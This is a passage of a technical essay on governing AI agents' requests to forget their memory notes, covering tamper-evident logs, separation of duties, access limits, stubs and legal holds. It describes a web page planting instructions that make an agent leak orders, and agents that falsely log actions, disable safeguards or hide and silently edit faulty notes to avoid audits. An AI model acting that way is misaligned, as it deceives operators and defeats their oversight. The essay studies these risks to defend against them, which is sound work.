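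Suppose someone instead changes the second entry to "Agent promises to look into the fee", which has the fingerprint 40. The auditor sees that the text no longer matches the recorded fingerprint, 58. If the person also changes the 58 to 40, the second link should be 3 × 31 + 40 = 133, which gives 33, but the log still has 51, so the check fails again.

If a chain tolerates redaction, someone could also blank out the agent's promise, and every link would still verify. The company should add an entry for each redaction, recording who approved it and when. The checking software should accept a blank entry only if it finds a matching approval later in the chain.

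Mnemo, an agent memory database with public source code, shows how an implementation can fall short. Its redaction function replaces a memory's text with a marker and keeps the fingerprints, as in the example. But any agent with write permission for a memory can redact or delete it. The software makes the change before trying to log it, and if the logging fails, it reports an error but leaves the change in place. If it can't read the last fingerprint in the log, it starts a new segment of the chain, so an auditor could mistake a deliberate break for a technical fault. A safer design would write the log entry first and delete nothing until it had confirmed that the entry was stored.

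### Why short entries need a salt

The fingerprint left in a redacted entry lets anyone test guesses at the missing text. For a standard note such as "Late payment, reason: divorce", fifty guesses at the reason might be enough to find it.

The software should therefore give each entry its own salt. With a 128-bit salt, anyone testing the word "divorce" would also have to guess which of about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible salts was used with it. The company stores the salt outside the log for as long as it keeps the text, so that auditors can check the text against the log, and deletes the salt when it redacts the text.

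If the customer kept a copy of the note and later wants to use it against the company, nobody can check that copy against the chain once the salt is deleted. The company could give her the salt along with her data before deleting its copy of the salt, so that she could prove the wording herself.

A salt doesn't hide anything else in the log. When Mnemo redacts everything about one person, it adds an entry containing that person's identifier and the number of each memory it redacted. Anyone who can read the log can still connect the person with those memories.

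### What a chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains, so the four links would also verify if the log left out something important. For example, the agent might have looked up the customer's account during the chat and seen the fee, but nobody recorded it.

Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions if something other than the log's writer assigns them. If the billing system numbers every request it receives, and the log contains requests 801 and 803 but not 802, an auditor knows to ask about the missing one. If the log's writer assigned the numbers, it could leave out an event and number the next one 802. Omitting an event that never passed through a system that numbers them also leaves no gap.

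A chain also preserves entries that were false when written. If the agent writes its own log, it can record that it entered the waiver when it did not. Having the harness write the log reduces this risk, because the harness can record the command the agent sent to the billing system and the system's reply. The harness may also be faulty or compromised, so for important events an auditor should compare the log with the billing system's own records.

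Finally, somebody with control of the whole log can replace it. The person who changed the promise could recalculate everything after it. The links would then be 31, 33, 11 and 10, and all would verify. The only sign of the change would be that the last link is 10 instead of 72, and an auditor could see this only with a copy of the old value kept somewhere that person couldn't reach.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking digital documents in a chain of timestamps in 1991, and their company, Surety, later published a fingerprint every week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*. To rewrite the chain unnoticed, a forger would have had to alter newspapers in libraries around the world. An operator can do something similar by sending the latest link and entry number to an outside party every hour. Any later change to entries older than the last copy can then be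 detected. The entry number also shows whether someone has cut entries off the end, which would leave a shorter but still valid chain.

In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a scheme to protect log entries written between copies. The machine that writes the log authenticates each entry with a secret key, then uses a one-way function to derive the next key and destroys the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can recalculate all the others. An intruder who takes over at three o'clock finds only the current key, so they can write false entries from then on but can't forge entries from two o'clock.

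The outside parties also have to compare what they receive, because a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to an auditor and another to a court. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, faces the same problem. Its logs arrange fingerprints in a tree, which lets anyone confirm that today's log contains all of yesterday's without downloading the whole log. For a log with a million entries, the proof takes about twenty fingerprints. If two people compare their versions and find that they can't both be part of the same log, they can prove that its operator cheated.

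### Separating the writer, the decider and the requester

These remedies work only if the agent can't control the software that applies them. The harness should write the record, a separate service should rule on forgetting requests, and the agent should have credentials for neither. This goes further than DeChant's rule against agents editing their memories, because it also protects the trace and the rulings on forgetting requests.

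| Part of the system | What it may do | What it must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Do its work, use its working memory and submit forgetting requests | Write to the trace or archive, or decide a request |
| Recorder in the harness | Add entries | Change or delete entries, or decide a request |
| Decision service | Approve or refuse requests and send each decision to the recorder | Change the trace |
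| Outside party | Receive the latest link and entry number | Change the log |

The recorder should run on a different machine from the agent's tools. If they share a machine and the agent has broad access to it, the agent may be able to alter the recorder or its files even without a password for either. Qin and colleagues propose putting a server between the agent's machine and the model. The server records every request and response before passing them on, can only add to its log, and stops the exchange if recording fails.

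That server misses any call that goes around it, such as one to another company's model, so the operator also has to block other routes. It records the harness's report of what a tool did without checking that the report is accurate. Because the exchange stops when recording fails, a full disk can halt every agent in the company. This is only an inconvenience for an agent that imports customer records, but an agent that handles emergency calls would need a second recorder.

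The decision service also needs protection. It should take the note's number from the agent's request, but look up the note's author, date and related incidents in the harness's records, because an agent or an attacker could misstate them. It should not be able to destroy originals. If the law or the retention schedule requires erasure, separate software can carry it out after the recorder has stored the decision. Someone who takes over the decision service could then hide notes from the agent, but could not directly destroy the evidence.

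Employees can defeat this arrangement if one administrator holds all the credentials. The company should give control of the recorder and of the decision service to different people, neither of whom runs the agent. The company itself may also want a record destroyed, as the spoliation cases show, so it should give the copies of the latest link to someone it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor.

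## Who may read what the agent no longer sees

Once an agent can no longer alter a suppressed note, the operator still has to decide who may read it. Access has to be limited to protect the privacy of the people the note describes, but someone must be able to read it to explain the fault. Sealing a note means naming its readers and their purposes, so the operator has to know what each reader is trying to find out.

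| Reader | Question | What this reader needs | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigator | What happened on 1 March, and why? | Every version of the note, with the related traces, settings and database records | Personal details that have nothing to do with the failure |
| Safety monitor | Is the agent doing something dangerous now? | Current traces, and any suppressed item about the system that set off an alarm | Items about unrelated work |
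| Auditor | Did the company follow its own rules? | Requests, decisions and dates, with a random sample of originals | The other originals |
| Court | What do the parties need to prove? | Whatever is relevant to the claim | Irrelevant material about other people |
| Affected person | What does the company hold about me? | Their own data, and the reasons for decisions about it | Other people's data |
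| Developer | How can we reproduce the fault and fix it? | The steps that led to it, with invented customer data | Names and account numbers |

The investigator should not report to the team that runs the agent, because under the Justice Department's December memorandum, prosecutors may ask whether independent staff could reconstruct what the agent did.

A safety monitor, which may be a person or another model, watches the agent as it works. Suppose a purchasing agent no longer sees its warning about a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details, and starts to make such a change. A monitor that can look up the warning can use it to stop the change. But if the monitor explains to the agent what happened last time, it puts the suppressed warning back into the agent's input.

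Developers may want to use an archive full of an agent's mistakes as training data. Training the next model on it would put the suppressed text into the weights, where no filter can block it. Permission to read a note for debugging should therefore not include permission to train on it.

### Software that can open a file counts as a reader

On 2 December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled on whether a man had given confidential documents to an AI agent by letting it open the folder they were in. The man, Alan Tillman, was representing himself in a trademark case that Airbnb had brought against him. Robinson (2026) recounts in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that Airbnb handed over settlement agreements, marketing data and an expert report under a protective order, which limits who may see such material and for what purpose. One clause required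 anyone who intended to submit the material to an AI tool to certify in writing beforehand that they could delete it from the tool, that nobody unauthorised could see it there, and that the environment was secure.

Tillman gave no such certificate. He kept the files on his own hard drive and let a workspace in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, open them. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the program access to the files was submitting them to it. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move the files where his tools could not access them. She also awarded Airbnb its expenses for the sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike the filings he had drafted with it.

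The ruling interprets the word "submit" in one order, and either side can still object to the district judge. Tillman had conceded that the program reviewed the expert report, so the case did not involve files that an agent could have opened but never did. Even so, an operator would be wise to assume that an agent has received everything in any folder it can open, including suppressed notes.

The order to move the files is close to suppression, because it lets Tillman keep reading them but bars his AI tools from doing so. He also told Airbnb that he "cannot independently certify" how the provider's retention and backup systems work. A company whose vendor hosts its archive has the same problem, and should ask the vendor about those systems before promising a customer or a court that a note is inaccessible.

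### Purpose limits, access logs and a second approval

The clause in Tillman's case came from a standard form in the *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Much of the rest of that form would suit an archive of agent notes. It restricts the use of confidential documents to the lawsuit, lists who may see them, and treats summaries and descriptions as copies. Lawyers must keep a record of everyone who has reviewed the documents or been given access. However, the permitted readers commonly include a document's author, which would let the agent read the suppressed notes it wrote.

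Under a purpose limit, a reader gets access to a particular item for a particular incident, and the access expires. An engineer who opens a service agent's note to study a missed fee waiver is not allowed to tell the sales team about the customer's divorce. Software can control which item the engineer opens and when access ends, but only company discipline can stop the engineer from sharing what the note says.

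The recorder should log the reader, item number, purpose and time before it releases any text. After the Kansas ruling, it makes sense to log standing permissions too, including those held by software. Someone outside the team then has to read the log. A developer who opened forty notes for an incident that involved three should have to explain why.

Two people should approve any request to read notes about identifiable people or to show an item to the agent again. One should know the incident well enough to judge whether the item is relevant. The other should report to a different manager and judge whether the purpose is allowed. Both decide from a short description rather than the text, and the software releases the item only after each has approved with separate credentials.

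Getting two people to approve access is slow, so the company needs an exception for emergencies. If an agent is changing bank details at three in the morning, one person on duty could open the warning for an hour and justify it to a second person the next day. Approvers who agree to every request only add delay, so the company can test them by occasionally sending a request they ought to refuse. They should not be able to block access required by a court order or by a customer's legal right to her own data.

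### The cockpit voice recorder

A cockpit voice recorder captures an airline crew's conversation, their radio calls and the sounds of the flight deck, and few people may hear the recording. The recording is closer to an agent's trace than to its memory store, because pilots do not consult it to fly and erasing it leaves their memories intact.

US rules let crews erase some of the cockpit voice recording. *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*, the general operating rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), allows crews to erase anything recorded more than 15 minutes earlier. For airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations sets the limit at 30 minutes. After a crash, the equipment must automatically stop recording and disable the erase function within ten minutes. That design requirement appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), and the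 general operating rule still referred to the same paragraph in June 2026.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires the operator to preserve the recording after an accident or a reportable incident until the investigating agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), takes custody of it or releases it. If the event ended the flight, the general operating rule also requires the operator to keep the recording for at least 60 days.

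These duties did not save the cockpit recording of a near-disaster in San Francisco. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) reports that in July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway instead of its runway, came down to 100 feet, and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. The recorder kept only the last two hours and had recorded over the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was. Investigators therefore had no direct evidence of how the crew made its decisions.

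The recording was lost without anyone pressing an erase button, and the automatic stop did not stop the recorder because there was no crash. A crew can save a recording by switching the recorder off after landing, but that depends on the people it recorded realising that something serious has happened. Preserving an agent's notes should not depend on the agent realising the same thing.

The NTSB counted 14 cases of overwritten cockpit voice recordings between 2003 and 2018 and at least 14 more after that, including the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in January 2024. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, now requires 25 hours of recording on new aircraft, phased in by aircraft size, at an extra cost of at most about $5,200 per aircraft. The general rule still allows an erase function, and it is unclear how that fits with the 25-hour minimum.

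The U.S. Code restricts access to the recordings. The NTSB may not publish them but must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. Under a separate section, someone who sues over a crash can obtain the recording only if a judge listens to it privately and decides that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then limit its use to that case and to people who need it, and seal it if it becomes evidence. An operator could likewise release only the relevant passage of a note at first, and the whole note only to a reader who can show that the passage is not enough.

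The FAA does not use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but it has no control over what their airline does with a recorder it gets back. A company that runs agents is in the airline's position, so its limits on access depend on its own enforcement.

### What oversight loses when the agent forgets

If the operator withheld the import note from the agent in April, a supervisor who asks the agent in May why it switched off the duplicate check will get no useful answer. The agent may also switch the check off again. Both are reasons to think suppression weakens oversight.

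The missing explanation matters less than it seems to, because the investigator still has the note, which is all the agent had to go on. An agent's account of itself can also be wrong in ways that are detectable only from the logs. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) found this in *Where the Evidence Lives* with Lita, a companion agent that chatted with nine of their colleagues for about a month.

Lita stored facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person story of how it was changing. The software was meant to merge similar entries in the habits and the story and raise their confidence ratings each time, but it never did, because it compared entries by splitting them at spaces and the Japanese entries had none. Lita still described itself as changing and growing through its conversations. Only one of the nine users agreed, but on average they rated its memory of past conversations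 above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers had checked the self-description against Lita's stored story, but they found the fault only four months later, when they audited the code and logs.

This was one small deployment with one bug, but the method can be used elsewhere. Ikeda and Ishikawa mark each claim an agent makes about itself as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The import agent wrote in its note that the import ran twice, which the duplicate accounts support. It also wrote that it switched off the check to save time. That motive is unresolved because the trace is gone, and asking the agent again would not resolve it.

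An investigator can learn more by recreating the conditions of 1 March on test data and running the same model many times. If the model switches off the check in 30 runs out of 100, it has a tendency to do so, whatever reason it gives. An agent that can't see the note is the right subject for this test, because the note did not exist on 1 March.

The risk that the agent repeats its mistake is more serious. If only the note keeps the check active, an operator who withholds it without replacing it returns the agent to the state in which it caused the failure.

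### What a stub has to say

A stub can keep the lesson if it states what still applies and leaves out the story. For the import note, it might read:

> The operator is withholding item 3107. Keep the duplicate check on for imports from the old customer database, because duplicate accounts can cause double billing. Only an engineer may switch it off. If a task seems to need the item, ask the operator.

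The number lets people find the original but does not describe it. The instruction has a stated scope, so the agent need not apply it to every import. The reason helps the agent recognise the same danger when a new program has a similar safeguard under another name. The stub leaves out who switched the check off and when.

Some information should not be kept only in a note. Ding and colleagues classify permissions and outstanding commitments as state, separate from memories. If a service agent's note about a divorce is also the only record of a promised fee waiver, withholding the note could cause the company to break its promise. The waiver belongs in a task list, with the account and the amount, because a summary can lose the exact detail that a later action needs. Restrictions are also safer in software than in a stub, because an agent may overlook or disobey a written instruction. For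 example, the harness can refuse any command that turns off the duplicate check.

Whoever writes the stub can get it wrong. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that software had written from long conversations. They found no support for 17 to 21% of the memories, even after searching more of the earlier conversation. One kind of error joins two true facts with an unsupported link. For instance, a memory might say that a user moved to Boston because of a new job when there is evidence of the move and the job but not of the connection between them. Models that screened the memories before storage let through 59 to 89% of the unsupported ones.

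A stub for the import note could easily introduce this error by stating that switching off the check caused the import to run twice. The note records only that the import ran twice after the check was switched off, and without the trace nobody can confirm that one caused the other. A person should therefore compare each stub with the original and remove anything from the stub that the evidence doesn't support.

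Stubs work less well for lessons that depend on judgement. A long note about how a negotiation with a supplier went wrong may teach an agent when to press and when to wait, and "be patient with this supplier" preserves very little of that. Liu and Zhao also found that leaving out a valid memory can harm later answers, as can a distorted one. Stubs can also reveal information. The agent can guess from the stub above that somebody once switched the check off. That hardly matters, but it would matter if a stub hinted at a customer's illness.

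Before relying on a stub, the operator can test it in the trial runs that compare the agent's work with and without the note. If the agent leaves the check on as reliably with the stub as with the note, the stub preserves the lesson. If not, the operator should improve the stub or enforce the rule in software before withholding the note.

### Showing the item to the agent again

The Kansas form allows a witness to see confidential documents only as far as they help the witness recall, relate or explain facts. A similar rule would suit an agent. It could be shown a suppressed note again if an investigator needed to know what an abbreviation in the note means, or if engineers were about to give the agent a job on the old database that the stub does not cover. Curiosity about how the agent would react would not be reason enough, especially if it asked for suppression because the note seemed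 to distress it.

A customer's question can also make the item relevant. If the customer asks whether an import has ever failed, the agent might honestly reply that it knows of none, and mislead them. Passing such a question to an employee who can read the note is usually better than showing the note to the agent.

The investigator should question the agent in a separate session that cannot write to its working memory. They should save the agent's first answers before showing it the note, then ask the same questions again. Anything that appears only in the second set of answers probably comes from the note and is not independent evidence. Afterwards the operator should seal the session trace, which now contains the note, and keep it away from any software that builds new memories from old sessions.

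### Requests as warnings

When an agent asks to forget a note, something about the note bothers it. The note may be false, planted by an attacker, or evidence of a shortcut, so it would be careless for the operator to ignore the request. But if every request brings suspicion on the agent, an agent that anticipates this may stop asking. It could put up with a harmful note, or quietly rewrite it if it has write access. It is plausible that an agent would anticipate suspicion, since an unfinished Claude model said it would soften its criticism for its trainer.

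Suppose an agent has 1,000 notes, 50 of which involve an undiscovered fault, and it asks to forget 40 notes, ten of them faulty. Checking those 40 would find ten faults, compared with about two in a random sample of 40. Now suppose the agent learns that requests lead to investigations, so it stops asking to forget nine of the ten faulty notes but still asks about the 30 harmless ones. The operator would then check 31 notes and find one fault, a lower rate than random checks would give.

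Pilots raised a similar worry about the longer recordings. Of the 37 commenters who wrote to the FAA about privacy, five, including the Teamsters union, feared that crews would talk less openly and that this could lead to mishaps. The FAA went ahead because it judged that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns. It also said it knew of no case in which it had misused a recording. Both positions rest on prediction, and it would be better to compare how openly crews talk when recorders keep two hours of audio and when they keep 25.

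U.S. law bars the NTSB from disclosing safety information that someone provides voluntarily, outside an accident investigation, if the board finds that disclosure would discourage others from coming forward. A pilot has a career to protect, but an agent may have no comparable reason to keep quiet unless training gives it one. Penalising forgetting requests that uncover faults could create such a reason, just as penalising candid notes may teach an agent to leave out its shortcuts.

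An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give many copies of an agent the same set of notes, some with planted faults and some harmless. They would tell one group that each request to forget triggers an audit of the agent's past work, tell another that audits are random and unconnected to requests, and tell a third nothing. They would then count the requests about faulty and harmless notes, and any silent edits. If the first group asked less often about the faulty notes and silently edited more of them, the operator would be losing information by treating requests as suspicious. If all three groups behaved alike, the operator could investigate every request without losing anything. The researchers should repeat the test with agents trained under each policy, because training may change behaviour even if a warning in the instructions does not.

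An operator can also watch for the effect in ordinary use by checking a random sample of notes each month alongside those the agent asked to forget. If faults become rarer among the notes it asked to forget but not in the random sample, the agent has probably become selective about its requests.

Until there is such evidence, the operator should examine the note in every request but not treat the request itself as misconduct. The operator should audit the agent's past work only when the agent is randomly selected or when something other than the request points to a problem, such as an open incident or a web page containing instructions to request forgetting. The developer should keep the results of these checks out of the agent's training score.

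## Deciding a forgetting request, with three worked cases

An operator who receives a forgetting request has to decide what the agent may read and what happens to the stored text. The procedure below combines the rules and techniques from the earlier sections. It is not an adopted standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The operator records the request and saves the note and its derived copies to the archive, which the agent can't read or change. The operator then checks for legal duties, judges the agent's reason, carries out the decision, leaves a stub and sets a review date.

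```
on forgetting_request(r):
    log(r)
    items = r.note + derived_copies(r.note)
    copy_to_archive(items)          # if this fails, stop and call a person
    if planted_text_suspected or person_demands_erasure:
        withhold(items)             # provisional

    for each part of items:
        must_keep  = on_legal_hold(part) or law_requires_keeping(part)
        must_erase = erasure_duty(part)
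        if must_erase and must_keep: fate = seal, erase when must_keep ends
        else if must_erase:          fate = erase
        else:                        fate = seal until the scheduled date

    access = judge(r.reason)        # withhold, correct or refuse
    if any part must be erased:     access = withhold

    log(access, fates, grounds)
    if access is withhold:          replace items with a stub
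    if access is correct:           replace items with corrected text
    if access is refuse:            leave or restore the items
    carry_out(fates)                # applies to the archive too
    set_review_date()
```

The code decides whether the agent can access a note separately from what happens to the note's text. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026), an Internet-Draft with no official standing, proposes a similar separation. It gives each memory separate values for current use, content availability, retention and validation, and changing one does not change the others. A note can therefore leave the agent's working memory while a legal hold protects it. If the operator has to erase only part of a note, the rest is kept as a redacted note.

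### Why the order matters

The operator logs the request first so that a record exists even if the next step fails. The operator copies the text before starting the legal checks because those can take days, and the text may disappear in the meantime. Google's Memory Bank, a hosted memory service, keeps old versions of a memory for 365 days by default. But once someone deletes the memory, those versions remain accessible for at most 48 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*. The service can also delete a memory by itself when new information contradicts it, which starts the same 48-hour period without a request.

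The duties to preserve evidence and to honor a customer's right to erasure come before the agent's reason because they apply however good or bad that reason is. The decision goes into the log before the software destroys anything. The stub has to replace the note in a single step; otherwise the agent could start a job with neither.

An agent with write access might also rewrite the note while its request is waiting. When a caller edits stored text on Anthropic's platform, it can attach a fingerprint of the text it last read, and the platform rejects the edit if the stored text has changed. The decision service should make the same check, so that an approval covers only the wording somebody reviewed.

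### The request record

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | Number and time, both assigned by the recorder |
| Requester | The session, and the person or key that started it |
| Item | Its number, and a salted fingerprint of the exact version |
| Reason | A code from a fixed list, with any free text stored separately |
| Context | A link to what the agent read before it asked |
| Copies | Derived copies found, how the software searched, and any training set that contains the item |
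| Duties | Each hold and each erasure demand in its own field, and the scheduled destruction date |
| Decision | What the agent may read, what happens to each part, who decided and why |
| Withholding | Exact start and end times |
| Readers | Who may open the archived item, and for what purpose |
| Next dates | Review and destruction |

The record of a request should not quote the note. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* calls for keeping a record of each deletion for one year. The three invented cases below use the periods from the hiring agent's example schedule: 12 months for ordinary notes, three years after closing for incident files, and two years after a note's destruction for the record of the request.

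### A note planted by a web page

On 3 May 2027 a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page that contains hidden instructions. It writes itself a note to send a copy of every large order to an outside address, and then sends copies of two orders there. On 10 May the agent notices that the note conflicts with the company's rules and asks to stop seeing it.

The harness finds the page in the trace and provisionally withholds the note. The company then treats the request as a security incident because memory drives an agent's tool calls. Microsoft (2026) argues in its guidance on AI memory that memory needs to be governed as rigorously as any system that can act.

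The note may be untrustworthy even though the agent wrote it itself. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which outsiders use ordinary queries to make an agent create a malicious memory. It also describes one in which a document plants a memory that affects the agent only in a later session.

A summary written on 7 May repeats the outside address. According to the survey, contamination can reappear from summaries and search indexes after a cleanup that seemed complete, so the company withholds this summary too and rebuilds it from the other notes.

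OpenClaw has a cruder safeguard, which marks an agent's main memory file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically if the agent edits it during a turn that used results from the network. From 3 May onward, this would have kept the planted instruction out of later sessions, along with everything else in the file.

Nobody expects a claim over the two leaked orders or has demanded erasure. Investigators close the incident on 30 June. At the review on 10 August, the company searches notes written since May for the outside address, to check whether the agent has read the page again.

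### A note about an abusive customer's health

On 2 February 2027, a customer in Berlin whose epilepsy medicine is late insults an online pharmacy's AI service agent for an hour. The agent writes a note about the insults, her epilepsy and her complaint. On 9 February, the agent asks to stop seeing the note because reading it is unpleasant.

Nobody can verify that reason, but withholding the note is easy to reverse, and the agent doesn't need her diagnosis to answer her next question. The pharmacy grants the request. It keeps the original for the staff handling her complaint and sets the review for 9 March or the day the complaint closes, whichever comes first.

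On 22 February the customer demands that the pharmacy delete everything about her health. Xie and colleagues distinguish requests about a whole category, like this one, from requests about a single fact. A person has to work out which items her request covers. These include the note, the conversation trace and a weekly summary, as well as records that never mention epilepsy, such as an order for an anti-seizure drug.

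Records like these are easy to miss. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, after cleanup a model could still recover 73% of the secrets that depended on a chain of records about different people or things, compared with 17% of those that depended on combining values. The pharmacy may also be legally required to keep some prescription and invoice records, and it should tell her which ones.

The urgency of the medicine is part of her complaint, which could still become a legal claim, so the pharmacy keeps the health details sealed for now and explains why. On 1 March it refunds her and settles the matter, so it no longer has a reason to keep the note. The next day it destroys the keys to the note and its copies. It keeps nightly backups of its keys for 14 days, so the last backup containing those keys expires on 16 March, before its answer is due on 22 March.

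The insults are also the customer's personal data, and so is the stub, which said to pass her to a supervisor if she became abusive again. The pharmacy replaces the stub with a rule for all customers.

### A note about a payment to the wrong supplier

On 7 September 2027 an agent mistakenly sends €48,000 to a company with a name similar to the supplier's. The agent records in a note that it compared names instead of account numbers. On 20 September the unpaid supplier threatens to sue, and the agent's company issues a legal hold and exports the note. A week later the agent asks for the note to be erased because it now checks every payment twice.

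The hold rules out erasure but not suppression. The company runs 50 sample payments on test data. The agent chooses the wrong supplier three times without the note and never with it. A manager outside the payments team refuses the request for now and sets a review for 18 October.

By then, engineers have made the payment software reject any account number that does not match the supplier's. In a new test with this check and a stub, the agent makes no wrong payments. Because the dispute concerns how the agent behaved, the company saves a copy of the agent's set-up before withholding the note. The two companies settle in March 2028, and on 31 March the agent's company releases the hold and closes the incident.

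### Access and retention in the three cases

| Case | What the model sees | What the company keeps | Who can read it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | From 10 May 2027, a stub telling it to send orders only to addresses in the supplier register | The note, the page as the agent received it, the old summary, the traces and the request record | Incident investigators and the safety monitor | 30 June 2030; the request record until 30 June 2032 |
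| Abusive conversation | From 9 February 2027, a stub about this customer; from 2 March, a rule for all customers | The full note until 2 March; then a decision record without her name or diagnosis, and any order records the law requires | Complaints staff until 2 March; then the privacy officer and auditors | The note is gone by 16 March 2027; the decision record goes on 16 March 2029 |
| Wrong payment | The full note until 18 October 2027; then a stub telling it to match account numbers | The note and its versions, traces, bank records, settings and the request record | The company's lawyers and investigators; the other side and the court, for relevant parts | 31 March 2031; the request record until 31 March 2033 |

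### The agent asks to forget that it asked

After the company withholds the note about the wrong payment, the agent's working memory may still contain a line saying that it asked to forget the note. Suppressing that line is also reasonable, because it points to the withheld note. The request record stays in the archive, but the agent never reads that record, so it has nothing further to ask to forget.

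An agent that no longer has a record of its forgetting request may submit it again. The decision service should look up the item number and return the earlier decision unless something has changed. An attacker might also use a second request to cover up the first, so a person should review any request that concerns another request.

### A hold and an erasure demand cover the same item

In Infantado and Leroux's draft, trying to delete an item under a legal hold returns an error. But the draft gives each item only one retention value at a time. If a company marks a note "pending deletion" after an erasure demand and a hold then begins, "legal hold" replaces the earlier value. The demand is then recorded only in the note's history, and somebody has to remember it when the hold ends. The request record avoids this by giving every hold and every demand its own field. The company erases the note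 when the last hold on it ends.

While the hold lasts, the company seals the parts it needs and erases the rest. Sometimes the two duties do conflict, for instance if a foreign court orders a company to keep data that a European customer is entitled to have erased, and no exception applies. The procedure can't resolve that, but the company's lawyers can ask the court to narrow the hold or accept a redacted copy. Meanwhile it is safer to keep the data sealed, because erasure can't be undone.

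Some encryption schemes make this conflict harder to manage. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) calculate each summary's key from the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying one message's key then makes every summary built on that message unreadable, without anyone having to find those summaries. The researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had the system forget them, and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys. The attacker recovered none of the secrets when the keys were linked, but when each item had an independent key, it recovered 67 of them, or at least their topics, from what the model had written.

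A company that uses linked keys could destroy evidence by accident. If a summary under a legal hold draws on messages from forty customers, granting any one customer's erasure request makes the whole summary unreadable. Before destroying a key, the company has to check every summary that depends on it and use a separate key to re-encrypt the parts it must keep.

### Thousands of requests arrive in a day

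Suppose a fault or an attack leads a company's agents to file 5,000 requests in one day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than 100 working days. Approving them automatically would let an attacker hide whatever warnings the agents rely on.

Many requests will probably share a cause, such as one web page or a bad software update, so a reviewer should group them by what the agents had read beforehand. Customers' erasure demands go first because they have legal deadlines. The harness should limit how much of an agent's memory it will withhold before a person has reviewed the request.

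That limit has to include derived copies. When Ameur and colleagues had their system forget a random 1% of the messages in ten long conversations, it lost 73% of the memories derived from those conversations. The model had written the memories from whole sessions and earlier summaries, so each depended on about 180 messages on average. If a share p of the messages is forgotten, a memory built from f messages survives with probability of about (1 − p)<sup>f</sup>. With 1% forgotten, the probability is 37% for a memory built from 100 messages and 96% for one built from four. When the model wrote from only four messages at a time, the measured loss fell to 3.8%.

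Losing memories also made the agent's answers worse. Its score on questions it should still have been able to answer fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from the surviving messages. An attacker could do more damage than this random test by choosing the messages that feed the most summaries. With suppression, the company can restore everything once it recognises the attack, which is another reason not to erase notes at an agent's request.

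### The item has already shaped a successor's training data

If a company has already trained a model on a note, the procedure can't remove the note from that model. It can only reveal the problem by listing training sets among the note's derived copies. Ameur and colleagues also exclude model weights from their guarantee.

If training has not started, the company can remove the item from the training set. If a legal hold covers that set, the company should first save a sealed copy of the old version.

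Once a note has been used in training, the response depends on who asked for it to be forgotten. An agent that finds a note distracting has asked only to stop seeing it itself, and a successor that has learned the lesson from thousands of examples is unlikely to be distracted in the same way. The company can test for that and otherwise leave the new model alone. A customer with a right to erasure has a stronger claim. The company should test whether the model can reproduce her details, stop using it for tasks where it might reveal them, and get legal advice on whether it has to retrain from a version that never saw them. Retraining a large model over one note would be very expensive, so the company should screen agents' notes before training on them.

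### What current memory products can do

SurrealDB's service comes closest to the procedure. Besides suppressing memories, it can preview how many records a request would affect. Forgetting needs its own permission, so an agent that can read and write memories can't necessarily forget them. But this permission is too broad. Someone with a key that allows forgetting one customer's records can also retire memories about every other customer by describing them in ordinary language.

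Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, can suppress all memories at once but not individual ones. If an administrator turns off personalisation, Copilot stops applying saved memories but does not delete them, according to Microsoft. The company's audit log does not record actions on memories.

Legal holds on a user's mailbox stop the permanent deletion of Copilot prompts and responses, according to Microsoft's retention guidance. As of May 2026, they did not protect Copilot's memories, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (davidrobbins, 2026). A user could therefore delete a memory during a lawsuit. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed retention of old versions of memories as in development, with release planned for September.

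Amazon's AgentCore Memory gives less protection against hasty deletion. AWS's *DeleteEvent* describes an operation that permanently removes an event from an agent's memory, so a company has to copy the event first.

| Part of the procedure | Closest existing function | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request function | SurrealDB's separate permission to forget | A way for an agent without that permission to ask, and for someone else to decide |
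| Archive | Version histories from Anthropic and Google Cloud | Reliable storage of a note's text after someone deletes the note |
| Legal hold | Microsoft's holds on Copilot chats | A hold that also covers memories and still allows suppression |
| Derived copies | Links kept by SurrealDB and OpenClaw | Longer chains, and notes that agents write directly |
| Stub | None | A notice that replaces the note in the same step |
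| Log of readers | Neo4j's audit function | Automatic logging; developers have to add it to each sensitive read |
| Link to training sets | None | A list of which notes went into which training set |

A developer can build the request function, the archive and the stubs in the harness without waiting for a vendor. A legal hold is harder to add from outside because the vendor's software deletes the memories. Until vendors offer legal holds for memories, the developer has to export each note when the agent writes it, since an export on the day a dispute begins may be too late.
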